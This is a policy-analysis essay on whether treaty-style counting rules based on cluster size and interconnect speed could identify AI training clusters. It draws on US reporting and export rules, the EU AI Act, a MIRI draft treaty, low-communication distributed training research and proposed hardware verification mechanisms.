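The size of a training run is measured in operations, and the capacity of a cluster in operations per second. A cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days if it ran at its theoretical maximum. Real clusters run below that maximum, and at 40 percent of it the run would take 29 days.

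### "Is training" and "could train"

An agreement could restrict data centres themselves, or what their owners train in them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues treat these as separate violations in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They suggest that states could look for forbidden data centres from outside, using satellite images, infrared sensors, customs records and data on electricity use. States could also use the power reaching a site to roughly estimate the number of operations performed there, although this may reveal only large violations. An owner could try to hide a data centre by building it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

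Detecting forbidden training inside a known data centre is harder. Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors on site would probably need chips that log their own activity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) outline several technical ways to check what a cluster has computed, including security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that record power use. They expect that states could evade these methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews could be ready sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

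The hidden fact *H* could be whether a cluster *is training* a large model or whether it *could train* one. An operator can start or stop training without moving any chips, so an inspector's correct answer may be wrong a day later. Whether the cluster could train such a model depends mostly on its hardware, which changes much more slowly and which its owner can declare or an inspector can count.

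"Could train" means little until the parties say how large a model and how much time they have in mind. Let *C* be the number of operations needed to train the model, *T* the time allowed, *P* the cluster's theoretical maximum in operations per second, and *u* the fraction of that maximum it achieves in practice. If its links are fast enough, the cluster is training-capable when

*u* × *P* × *T* ≥ *C*.

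With *C* = 10²⁶, *u* = 0.4 and *T* = 90 days, *P* must be at least 3.2 × 10¹⁹, or about 32,000 H100s. If *T* is a year, about 8,000 are enough. A rule would therefore need a low threshold to cover a developer willing to train for a year, but that threshold would also cover many more clusters.

A counting rule works much better for whether a cluster could train AI models than for whether it is training them. The drawback is that governments mainly fear the models, and the rule would count a cluster that could train them even if it were only ever used for inference.

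American export policy includes a rule based on use. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned exporters that they could face licence requirements or penalties if they knew their chips were being used to train AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. To apply such a rule, officials need evidence of what the buyer is doing and what the exporter knew about it.

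Electric power is easier to observe, but observers can infer little from it about how a facility is used. A July 2025 executive order on building data centres (Federal Register, 2025) applies the same threshold, more than 100 megawatts of new load, to facilities for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation.

### Two candidate rules

No government or researcher appears to have proposed either of the following rules. They are constructions that apply SALT II's reasoning to AI clusters.

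The first is a threshold rule: every cluster with a theoretical maximum above *X* operations per second, and with links between its machines faster than *Y*, shall be considered training-capable. Its whole capacity then counts toward a national ceiling *L*. If *P(x)* is the capacity of cluster *x*, a party complies if

Σ *P(x)* ≤ *L*,

where the sum runs over all its clusters that exceed both *X* and *Y*. What a cluster is used for appears nowhere in the formula.

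Suppose *X* is 10²⁰ and a country has three clusters with fast links and a capacity of 2 × 10²⁰ each. One is training a model and the other two run inference. The rule counts 6 × 10²⁰, which is correct if the parties care about which clusters could train, but 4 × 10²⁰ too high if they care about which are training. The rule can also undercount, since two clusters of 0.9 × 10²⁰ each would count as zero even if their owner found a way to train one model across both.

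The second construction is a type rule. If a party is known to have trained a model above a stated size on one cluster, all its clusters of the same design count as training-capable. This corresponds to SALT II's one-test rule for MIRVs.

The type rule's obvious weakness is that it depends on what is "known". Radars can track a missile test, but a training run takes place indoors. Other governments might learn of it only because the developer announced a new model, and a developer that wanted to keep its clusters out of the count could decline to say where it trained the model. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a design. Each missile type belonged to one country's armed forces, but chip makers sell the same machines to many companies, so one company's training run could cause a competitor's inference cluster to be counted because both had bought the same equipment.

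Exemptions for clusters that their owners had made unable to train would be a further question, as they were for bombers under SALT II.

### The American reporting rules

The closest real test to the threshold rule was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to give its location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own definition, a cluster qualified if it met all of these conditions:

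- Its machines were physically together in one data centre.
- They were "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Two machines could satisfy this through a chain of fast links, without a direct one.
- It had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 100,000 H100s would reach the last threshold. But the order did not specify how precise the numbers in these operations had to be. An H100 can do about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips would be enough if 8-bit operations counted. An owner with 70,000 could therefore have argued that the cluster was above the threshold or below it.

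A company that possessed a cluster of this size had to report it regardless of its use, even if the company ran only inference on it. In that respect the order worked like a counting rule, but it set no ceiling, so the owner of a reported cluster could keep adding chips.

Another provision, on foreign customers who train models on rented American computers, used the treaties' characteristic wording. Until the Secretary decided otherwise, a model "shall be considered" to have potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster of the kind just described. The observable facts were the amount of computation and the cluster, and the hidden fact was what the model could do. This is a counting rule in form, but it classified models rather than clusters.

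In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regulation to carry out the reporting requirement. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) raised the link-speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s, which would have excluded some clusters with slower links. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, so the rule would have covered a cluster spread over several buildings if fast links joined them.

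BIS also tightened the rules for calculating a cluster's capacity. A multiplication followed by an addition was to count as two operations, because counting it as one could have halved the cluster's apparent capacity. The capacity had to be calculated "without sparsity", which ruled out the higher speed that makers often advertise for chips that can skip certain multiplications by zero.

Companies would have reported every quarter and listed any cluster they planned to acquire in the next six months. BIS thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. It wanted to know how many American companies were developing powerful models, planned to, or could because they had "the computing hardware necessary to develop" them.

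The proposal would still have been a poor basis for the type rule, because it defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including the fine-tuning of a finished model. Under that definition, briefly fine-tuning a model on one cluster would make every cluster of the same design countable. A type rule would need a minimum size for the training run, such as the 10²⁶ operations that BIS used for its separate reports on models.

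Neither American text is in force. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the regulation as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and there is no sign that Commerce adopted the proposal afterwards.

### Export controls and the chips made to fit them

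The United States had used link speed as a legal test a year before the executive order, and chip designers soon responded to it. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip came under the main threshold only if its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total and its processing speed (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) was at least 4,800.

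Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carried 600 GB/s. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but links of only 400 GB/s. It later did the same with the H100, cutting the links from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s to make the H800. Both new chips fell below the link threshold, so the rule didn't cover them, although they kept the main processing speed of the chips it was written for. How much the slower links hindered training is a separate question.

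In October 2023 Commerce removed the link condition. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough by itself, so the rule covered the A800 and H800. The revision also covered some lower-scoring chips that had a lot of processing power for their area, because a buyer could otherwise have replaced one large chip with several small ones.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing score of less than half the new threshold, but its links ran at 900 GB/s, as fast as the H100's. Link speed no longer affected whether a chip needed a licence, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it. Each version of the rule influenced the design of the next chip, much as START I's formula for new missiles gave their owners a reason to choose heavier reentry vehicles.

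These speeds are not directly comparable with those in the executive order. The 600 GB/s threshold applied to the combined speed of all of one chip's links to other chips, while the order's 100 Gbit/s applied to the network between machines. The units also differ, since a gigabyte is eight gigabits. More importantly, the export rule classified individual chips, so it did not limit how many uncontrolled chips a buyer could join into a cluster.

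The 2023 controls have outlasted the more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, a framework for chip exports worldwide that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration said that May that it would rescind the rule, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised that the earlier rules remained in effect. According to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*, BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 licence requirements still applied to companies headquartered in listed countries or in Macau, even when they operated elsewhere.

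### A presumption that the owner can contest

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. These provisions have applied since August 2025.

A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, but under Article 52 the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can accept or reject the argument, so the presumption is rebuttable, unlike those in the treaties' counting rules.

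Rebuttal makes sense when the regulator can demand documents and test the model. Between rival governments, it would bring back the problem that counting rules avoid, because one side would have to judge the other's evidence about a hidden fact. The European threshold also depends on what a developer has actually done, so applying it requires a record of the training run, which mostly has to come from the developer.

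### The cluster limit in MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these texts that puts a limit on unmonitored clusters. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to be catastrophic. The proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored facilities, it would ban any concentration of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

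The limit on chips is very low, but it makes sense beside the limits on training. An unmonitored owner running 16 H100s at half their maximum speed with 16-bit numbers could reach the level that requires approval (10²² operations) in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the banned level (10²⁴). Using 8-bit numbers would halve both times.

This ban resembles a counting rule because it applies regardless of what the chips do. Someone with 20 H100s in an unmonitored building would violate it even if they ran only weather forecasts. The threshold determines where inspection is needed, but inside monitored facilities the draft would have inspectors look for the hidden fact itself. They would have continuing physical access and would begin by finding out whether the chips were being used for training or inference.

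Scher and colleagues also note that a fixed threshold would control less over time, citing an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, the parties would have to lower the cluster threshold at the same rate, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. SALT II's negotiators had no comparable problem, because the number of warheads an existing missile could carry did not grow each year without modification.

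### What Baker took from nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the fullest comparison with arms control. Mauricio Baker examined how nuclear agreements were verified and whether states could verify an agreement on AI training that used thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that they probably could, if they prepared well. He was assessing checks on the computation itself, using mechanisms built into the chips, rather than a counting rule that would make such checks unnecessary.

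He considered three obstacles and found a nuclear precedent for overcoming each:

- Owners may fear that inspectors will steal secrets. But nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases.
- Inspections cost money and interrupt work. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as the inspections states already accept to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, or less.
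- Governments have little experience or legal authority for verifying AI agreements. The strongest nuclear systems also grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles.

The first two answers depend on technology that was still under development. States would need a secure, affordable way to check chips without revealing the owner's models or data. Nuclear inspectors could do much of their work by counting objects and using tape measures, but nobody can identify a computation that way.

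Baker says little about counting rules beyond a footnote on New START's change to inspected counts, and he does not propose a counting rule for clusters. His third precedent could support using such a rule as an early, weaker system while engineers develop better checks, but that is an inference from his history.

Early safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on nuclear facilities that states had declared. Baker notes that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones while under those safeguards, and the Agency did not notice. Governments later agreed on stronger measures, and Baker found no known major failure of the improved system, though few states had tested it. A counting rule that relied on declarations would have the same weakness as the early safeguards, because it would miss any cluster that nobody reported or found.

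### Has any government proposed such a rule?

There is no public sign that any government had proposed a counting rule for AI clusters by late 2026. The texts that come closest differ in what they classify and in what follows:

| Text | Test | Consequence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Cluster in one data centre, links over 100 Gbit/s, 10²⁰ operations per second | Owner reports it | Revoked in 2025 |
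| Commerce proposal (2024) | Cluster with links over 300 Gbit/s and over 10²⁰ operations per second | Owner reports it | Not known to have been adopted |
| Export rule (2022) | Chip with links of at least 600 GB/s and a processing score of at least 4,800 | Exporter needs a licence | Revised in 2023 |
| Export rule (2023 revision) | Chip with a processing score of at least 4,800, or less if densely packed | Exporter needs a licence | Licence requirements still apply |
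| EU AI Act | Model trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Extra duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | In force |
| MIRI draft (2025) | Chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only allowed in a monitored facility | Private proposal |

None of the four adopted government measures limits how much training-capable hardware a country may have. The MIRI draft would limit unmonitored clusters, but no government backs it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still described it as an example of an agreement governments could make.

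American policy on AI hardware has meanwhile remained focused on exports, and the government has hesitated to expand even those controls. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official called the discussions about it preliminary.

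## Do interconnect and scale tell training clusters from the rest?

The threshold rule would count a cluster as training-capable if its theoretical maximum exceeds *X* and the links between its machines are faster than *Y*. The rule works only if large training runs need both size and fast links, and clusters built for other work usually lack one of them. But clusters that serve large models often have both, and developers are learning to train without fast links.

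### What size measures

A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second needs 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations if it achieves 40 percent of its maximum speed. It needs 39 days at 30 percent, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes for a very large run.

Reaching the threshold with 16-bit numbers takes 100,000 H100s, but it takes far fewer of the newer chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, calculates that 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips could do 2 × 10²² operations per second on 10 gigawatts of power. That is 5.4 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which matches the GB200's speed with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, about 18,500 GB200s would reach the threshold and draw about 50 megawatts. With 16-bit numbers they run at half the speed, so it would take 37,000 chips and 100 megawatts.

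A cluster a tenth of that size, with 1,850 GB200s or 10,000 H100s, does not count under the rule. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, it still completes 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. The size threshold therefore separates clusters by speed, and some clusters below it can still train such a model.

The test works better for bigger models. The largest known training run in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. A cluster at the threshold would need 145 days for a run of that size, and one a tenth as large would need four years. Few developers would wait that long, because by then the model would be out of date. If the parties care only about models trained with far more than 10²⁶ operations, a small cluster working alone is a minor loophole.

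### Which uses need fast links?

In ordinary training, each chip processes part of a batch of data and computes a gradient, which describes how the model's weights should change to fit that part. The chips combine their gradients before any chip starts the next batch. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, so a slow link or a single failed chip holds up the whole cluster.

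Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that developers normally use links that carry hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one machine and tens of gigabytes per second between machines. The 100 Gbit/s in President Biden's executive order is 12.5 gigabytes per second, and the 300 Gbit/s in the later Commerce proposal is 37.5. Both figures are roughly the speeds used between machines in ordinary training.

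Engineers can work around slower links to some extent. DeepSeek trained V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (or weights), on H800s, chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the first export rule. Avraham and colleagues explain that the slower links led DeepSeek to give up one common way of splitting a model, in which several chips share the work of each layer, and to limit how many machines each piece of text passed through.

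Inference needs fast links for a different reason. Stored as 8-bit numbers, V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a machine with eight of them has 640, too little even for the weights. The owner has to split the model across several machines, which must exchange intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. At 50 tokens a second, the machines have 20 milliseconds to produce each token. Avraham and colleagues put a round trip over the internet at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so ordinary internet links would be too slow.

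However, inference needs fast links only among the chips that hold one copy of the model. If a copy takes 16 chips, a cluster of 100,000 can run 6,250 copies, which don't need to exchange data with each other. Ordinary training needs fast links across the entire cluster. A data centre built only for inference could therefore have much slower links between its groups of chips, though whether such limits should exempt it is a separate question. An owner who wants to use the same chips for training one month and inference the next has good reason to buy fast links throughout, and the rule would then count the cluster.

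### How much inference would the rule catch?

The answer depends on two shares that companies rarely publish. Let *s* be the share of all AI computing power in clusters above both thresholds, and *i* the share of those clusters' capacity that goes to inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the world's total at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many H100s. The inference capacity that the rule catches is then

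*s* × *i* × 15.7 million.

If both shares are a quarter, the result is about 1 million H100-equivalents. If both are three quarters, it is nearly 9 million, more than half of the world's AI computing power. These shares are only illustrations, but even the lower result equals ten clusters at the threshold. The true figure has probably been rising, since Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reported in late 2026 that modern AI clusters typically have more than 100,000 chips.

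Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second in training, with 8-bit numbers. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 19 days. If Microsoft trained one such model a year there and served users the rest of the time, the rule would count the site as training-capable for the 346 days it spent on inference. In practice, experiments and smaller training runs would fill some of those days. The remaining days are an overcount only if the parties want to limit training itself and not the capacity for it.

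### Training that rarely synchronises

The rule undercounts if developers can train a large model across clusters that are each too small to count or are joined only by slow links. Until recently this was infeasible. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 by ordinary methods over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of the 235,000 updates would take eight days to send.

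In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", that avoids most of this traffic. It divides the chips into groups, each with fast links inside it and a complete copy of the model. A group trains by itself on its own data for many steps and only then compares notes with the others. Let θ be the weights that all *M* groups start from, and θₘ the weights that group *m* has reached after *H* steps. The average change is

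Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

In the simplest version, every group then replaces its weights with θ − Δ and continues training. If one weight starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.96, the average change is 0.07 and both continue from 0.93. DiLoCo itself adds momentum, so changes in the same direction build up across rounds.

The groups communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step. According to Epoch AI, the inventors could raise *H* to 500 with only a small loss in model quality. Developers have since cut the traffic further by sending only the largest changes, rounding them to a few bits, or sending one part of the model while the chips continue to train.

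While the groups work separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and the average of those copies is not quite what the chips would have produced together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this trade of "aggregation quality" for less communication as the method's central limitation.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used a newer version to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, where ordinary training needed 198. These are links between data centres, so they are not strictly comparable with the executive order's 100 Gbit/s between machines. Still, a threshold of that size would have been a sensible test for ordinary training but would miss the new method, which needed less than a hundredth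 of that bandwidth.

### The largest runs so far

Several small companies have trained models over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with up to 20 groups at a time, each using at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each group trained for 20 minutes, compressed its changes to the model by a factor of more than 146, and then spent 70 seconds exchanging them with the other groups. Avraham and colleagues divided a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, by layers, so that a volunteer with one consumer graphics card could hold part of it. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports dividing a much larger model in a similar way among 48 separate chips.

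The table compares these with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect. The operation counts are estimates from the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Links | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Internet | 18% of time spent synchronising |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Internet | 37% less efficient than an H100 cluster |
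| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | 5.5% of time spent synchronising |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | About 1,300 Mbit/s down, 860 up | 35% slower than chips in one place |

Parameter counts are a misleading guide to the scale of these runs. Orion-100B has the most parameters, but its developers stopped after two days to save money, and it used about 1/700 as many operations as Covenant-72B. Cruz calls it a demonstration that the system works, not a complete training run. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a still larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025 over links of 1 Gbit/s. Its press release was a response to the publicity for Covenant-72B, and the parameter count alone does not show that its run used more operations.

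Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence, but training it took only about 1/200 of 10²⁶ operations. The group sizes and times in the paper imply that its network performed about 8 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ would take 40 years. Epoch AI had put the same network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, perhaps by counting something closer to the chips' theoretical speed. Even at that rate, it would take three and a half years.

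The table measures losses in time and speed; the quality of the finished model is harder to judge. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data centre. On a test of common-sense completion, Covenant-72B did worse, scoring 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models had different training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the slow links.

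A proper comparison needs the same model trained both ways. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) makes this comparison for models of up to 9 billion parameters with eight groups, and finds almost no difference. One 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 when trained the ordinary way. But *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a clearly worse result for a run across three supercomputer sites, with a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. That experiment used one small model and synchronised only every 1,000 steps, so it is weak evidence of what a well-funded developer could do.

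### How far could it go?

The loss grows with the number of groups. From published DiLoCo experiments, Epoch AI calculates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, *N* groups need about

*N*^0.195

times as many operations as one dense cluster to get an equally good model. For 10,000 groups this is a factor of 6, the figure Epoch AI gives, with the warning that the extrapolation is naive.

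For ten groups the factor is about 1.6. Ten clusters, each a tenth of the threshold, could match a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 45 days, compared with 29 days for a single cluster at the threshold. The rule would count the single cluster in full and the ten smaller ones as zero. This calculation extrapolates from much smaller models, but in Google's experiments the gap between the two methods narrowed as the models grew, so the ten clusters may need less time than estimated here.

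Hardware is the tighter constraint for volunteers and small companies. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest ordinary runs. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and ordinary runs 5-fold. At those rates the gap would close in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that it will close in the 2020s, because somebody would have to gather the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷.

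A company or government that already owns many data centres does not have this problem, and it can also build fast links between them. Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The links would be well above any *Y* under discussion, so the rule would count the sites together unless it required all the machines to be in one data centre.

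### When inference is part of training

Developers now put a large share of their computation into reinforcement learning, which they use to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and it usually takes more chip time than adjusting the weights because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from their own memory.

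The chips that write the attempts don't need fast links to the chips that adjust the weights, because they can work with a copy of the model that is a few updates old until the new one arrives. Prime Intellect used this method in INTELLECT-2, which trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model with the help of more than 800 separate machines. According to Epoch AI, the machines writing attempts used four times as much computation as those doing the training.

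With that division, a reinforcement learning run of 10²⁶ operations would need only 2 × 10²⁵ of them on tightly linked chips. A cluster a tenth the size of the threshold could finish that share in 58 days, if enough inference machines elsewhere did the rest at the same pace. Most of the computation would run on hardware that nobody would classify as a training cluster.

Reinforcement learning also makes it less definite whether a cluster is training. Suppose an inspector finds 50,000 chips answering mathematics questions. If the answers go to customers, the chips are serving a product, and if they go to a scoring program, the chips are helping to train the next model. The work looks much the same on the chip. To limit clusters that *are training*, negotiators would have to decide whether these chips count, and the inspector would have to trace where the answers go after they leave the building.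 A limit on clusters capable of training avoids this question only for clusters large enough to count.

INTELLECT-2 is only modest evidence about the largest developers, because Prime Intellect trained its bigger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster. But Epoch AI expects much of the work in a future 10-gigawatt cluster to be reinforcement learning and generating training data, and both are easier to spread across sites than the initial training.

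### Flight tests and software

SALT II's type rule relied on the 15 to 20 test flights that a MIRVed missile needed, which American radars could follow. A cluster, by contrast, switches from inference to training when its operator loads different software, and the operator can switch it back the same evening. In one of Google's experiments, the software added idle chips to a run in progress and later released them, in a pattern that simulated day and night. The run grew from four groups of chips to as many as sixteen at times, and in the most generous case it finished in 62 percent of the usual time. Douillard presents this as a way to use spare capacity "wherever it sits". For a counting rule, this means the amount of hardware in a training run can change several times a week even though the amount that could join one stays fixed.

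Developers have to test new training software, but they can do most of the testing on small models. Cruz describes more than 700 experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model before his team increased the model's size 67-fold in a month. The nearest equivalent for a missile would be testing a desktop model hundreds of times and then flying the full-size missile once.

The one-test rule would also cover too many AI clusters. If one demonstration meant counting every cluster capable of the same thing, nearly every large AI cluster in the world would count already. A successful MIRV test was evidence about one type of missile, because the bus and the booster were built for each other. But low-communication training is a published technique that works on many kinds of chip, and Google has combined two generations of its own chips in a single run.

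### The case for dense clusters

Developers of the most powerful models still prefer to put their chips close together. According to Epoch AI, a network across many sites has more points of failure, needs more complicated software, and requires permits from many local authorities. A dense cluster can also run any training method, including future ones that might need more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can get power for, and to spread a training run across several sites only when they have to.

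*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres are attractive to regulate because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. It distinguishes big companies that join their own distant clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies' sites remain large and visible even when joined, so splitting a training run among them weakens a limit on single clusters much more than it weakens a count of everything a company owns. The communities' computers are harder to count, but for now the communities are far behind the companies. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as something states would have to look for separately from hidden data centres.

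Developers may stop preferring dense clusters even without regulation. Google's researchers developed their method largely to cope with chip failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training did useful work 58 percent of the time, even when it could continue without the broken parts. Training split across eight loosely connected groups did useful work 88 percent of the time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* predicts that training of this kind will become necessary as clusters spread across regions. However, Tom's Hardware describes fast links between sites that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing. These would keep distant clusters above *Y*, although they cannot remove the delay that comes with distance.

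The most useful evidence would be a controlled comparison at around 10²⁵ operations, some 20 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B. One developer would train the same model on the same data twice, once in a dense cluster and once in eight or more groups with links well below 100 Gbit/s, and publish how much extra computation the separated version needed to reach the same quality. If it needed three times as much, fast links would remain a fair sign of a serious training cluster. If it needed only 10 percent more, link speed would be a nearly worthless proxy, and the parties would have reason to drop it, as the Commerce Department did for chips in 2023. They would then have to count by size alone, with a threshold low enough to include clusters that matter only in combination. That rule would cover still more inference. To find out how much more, the parties would need operators'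 records of what their largest sites do each month, including how much of the inference feeds back into training.

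## What could take an inference cluster out of the count?

The threshold rule would count a large inference cluster in full even if its owner never trained a model on it. SALT II dealt with a similar overcount by exempting aircraft with a visible feature showing that they could not perform the counted mission. A comparable feature for a cluster would have to prevent large-scale training while leaving inference useful, and another government would have to be able to check it. A promise to use the cluster only to serve customers would not be enough, and neither would inference software, which the operator can replace within hours.

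The best candidate is the network. Inference needs fast links only within each group of chips that holds a copy of the model, so slow links between groups should hinder training much more than inference.

Satellites cannot photograph a cable between two racks, so checking this feature takes more access than checking a bomb bay. Wasil and colleagues include a networking limit among the restrictions an agreement might place on data centres, and they sort ten verification methods by the access each needs. States could use five of them without the other side's consent, including satellite images, whistleblowers and records of large payments. Three more are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on agreed changes to the chips, which would report their location or any forbidden use. A whistleblower might reveal a hidden fast link, but confirming that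 a whole cluster has only slow links would take inspectors or modified hardware.

Under a counting rule, an owner who refused this access would not be breaking the agreement. The cluster would simply count in full.

### Chips in fixed groups

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a "fixed set". *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes it as a small set of chips with fast links to one another that the owner cannot easily connect to other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips whose outside link can carry the text of questions and answers but is too slow for gradients.

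Something has to stop the owner from adding faster links later. Scher and Thiergart discuss one option, which is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip to control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. An enclosure around both destroys the AI chip if it detects tampering. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

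An inspector would check the size of each group and the condition of the enclosures, without seeing any code or data. The main drawback for the owner is that chips locked into small groups cannot join a large training run when demand for inference falls. To reverse the change, the owner would have to defeat the lock on every group or buy new chips. That could take a long time, unless one design flaw let the owner open all the locks.

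The idea also appears in American export policy proposals. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling chips in fixed sets to prevent unauthorised training, but warns that some of the mechanisms it lists may need years of research before they are secure.

### Slow links between ordinary racks

An operator could also keep ordinary chips and slow down the network between them. The most detailed design is Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which works as follows:

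1. The operator divides the data centre into groups just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. In Lucid's example, a group is one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.
2. A device on each rack's outside link limits traffic to 1 Gbit/s in each direction, averaged over a minute.
3. A router sends each customer's request to a rack chosen at random, so that one rack cannot easily send data to another.
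4. Inspectors look inside the machines for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. Cameras and spot checks then guard against later changes.

The limiting device measures only the volume of traffic, so the operator can encrypt the contents. If the two sides distrust each other's equipment, they can install two devices in a row, one made by each.

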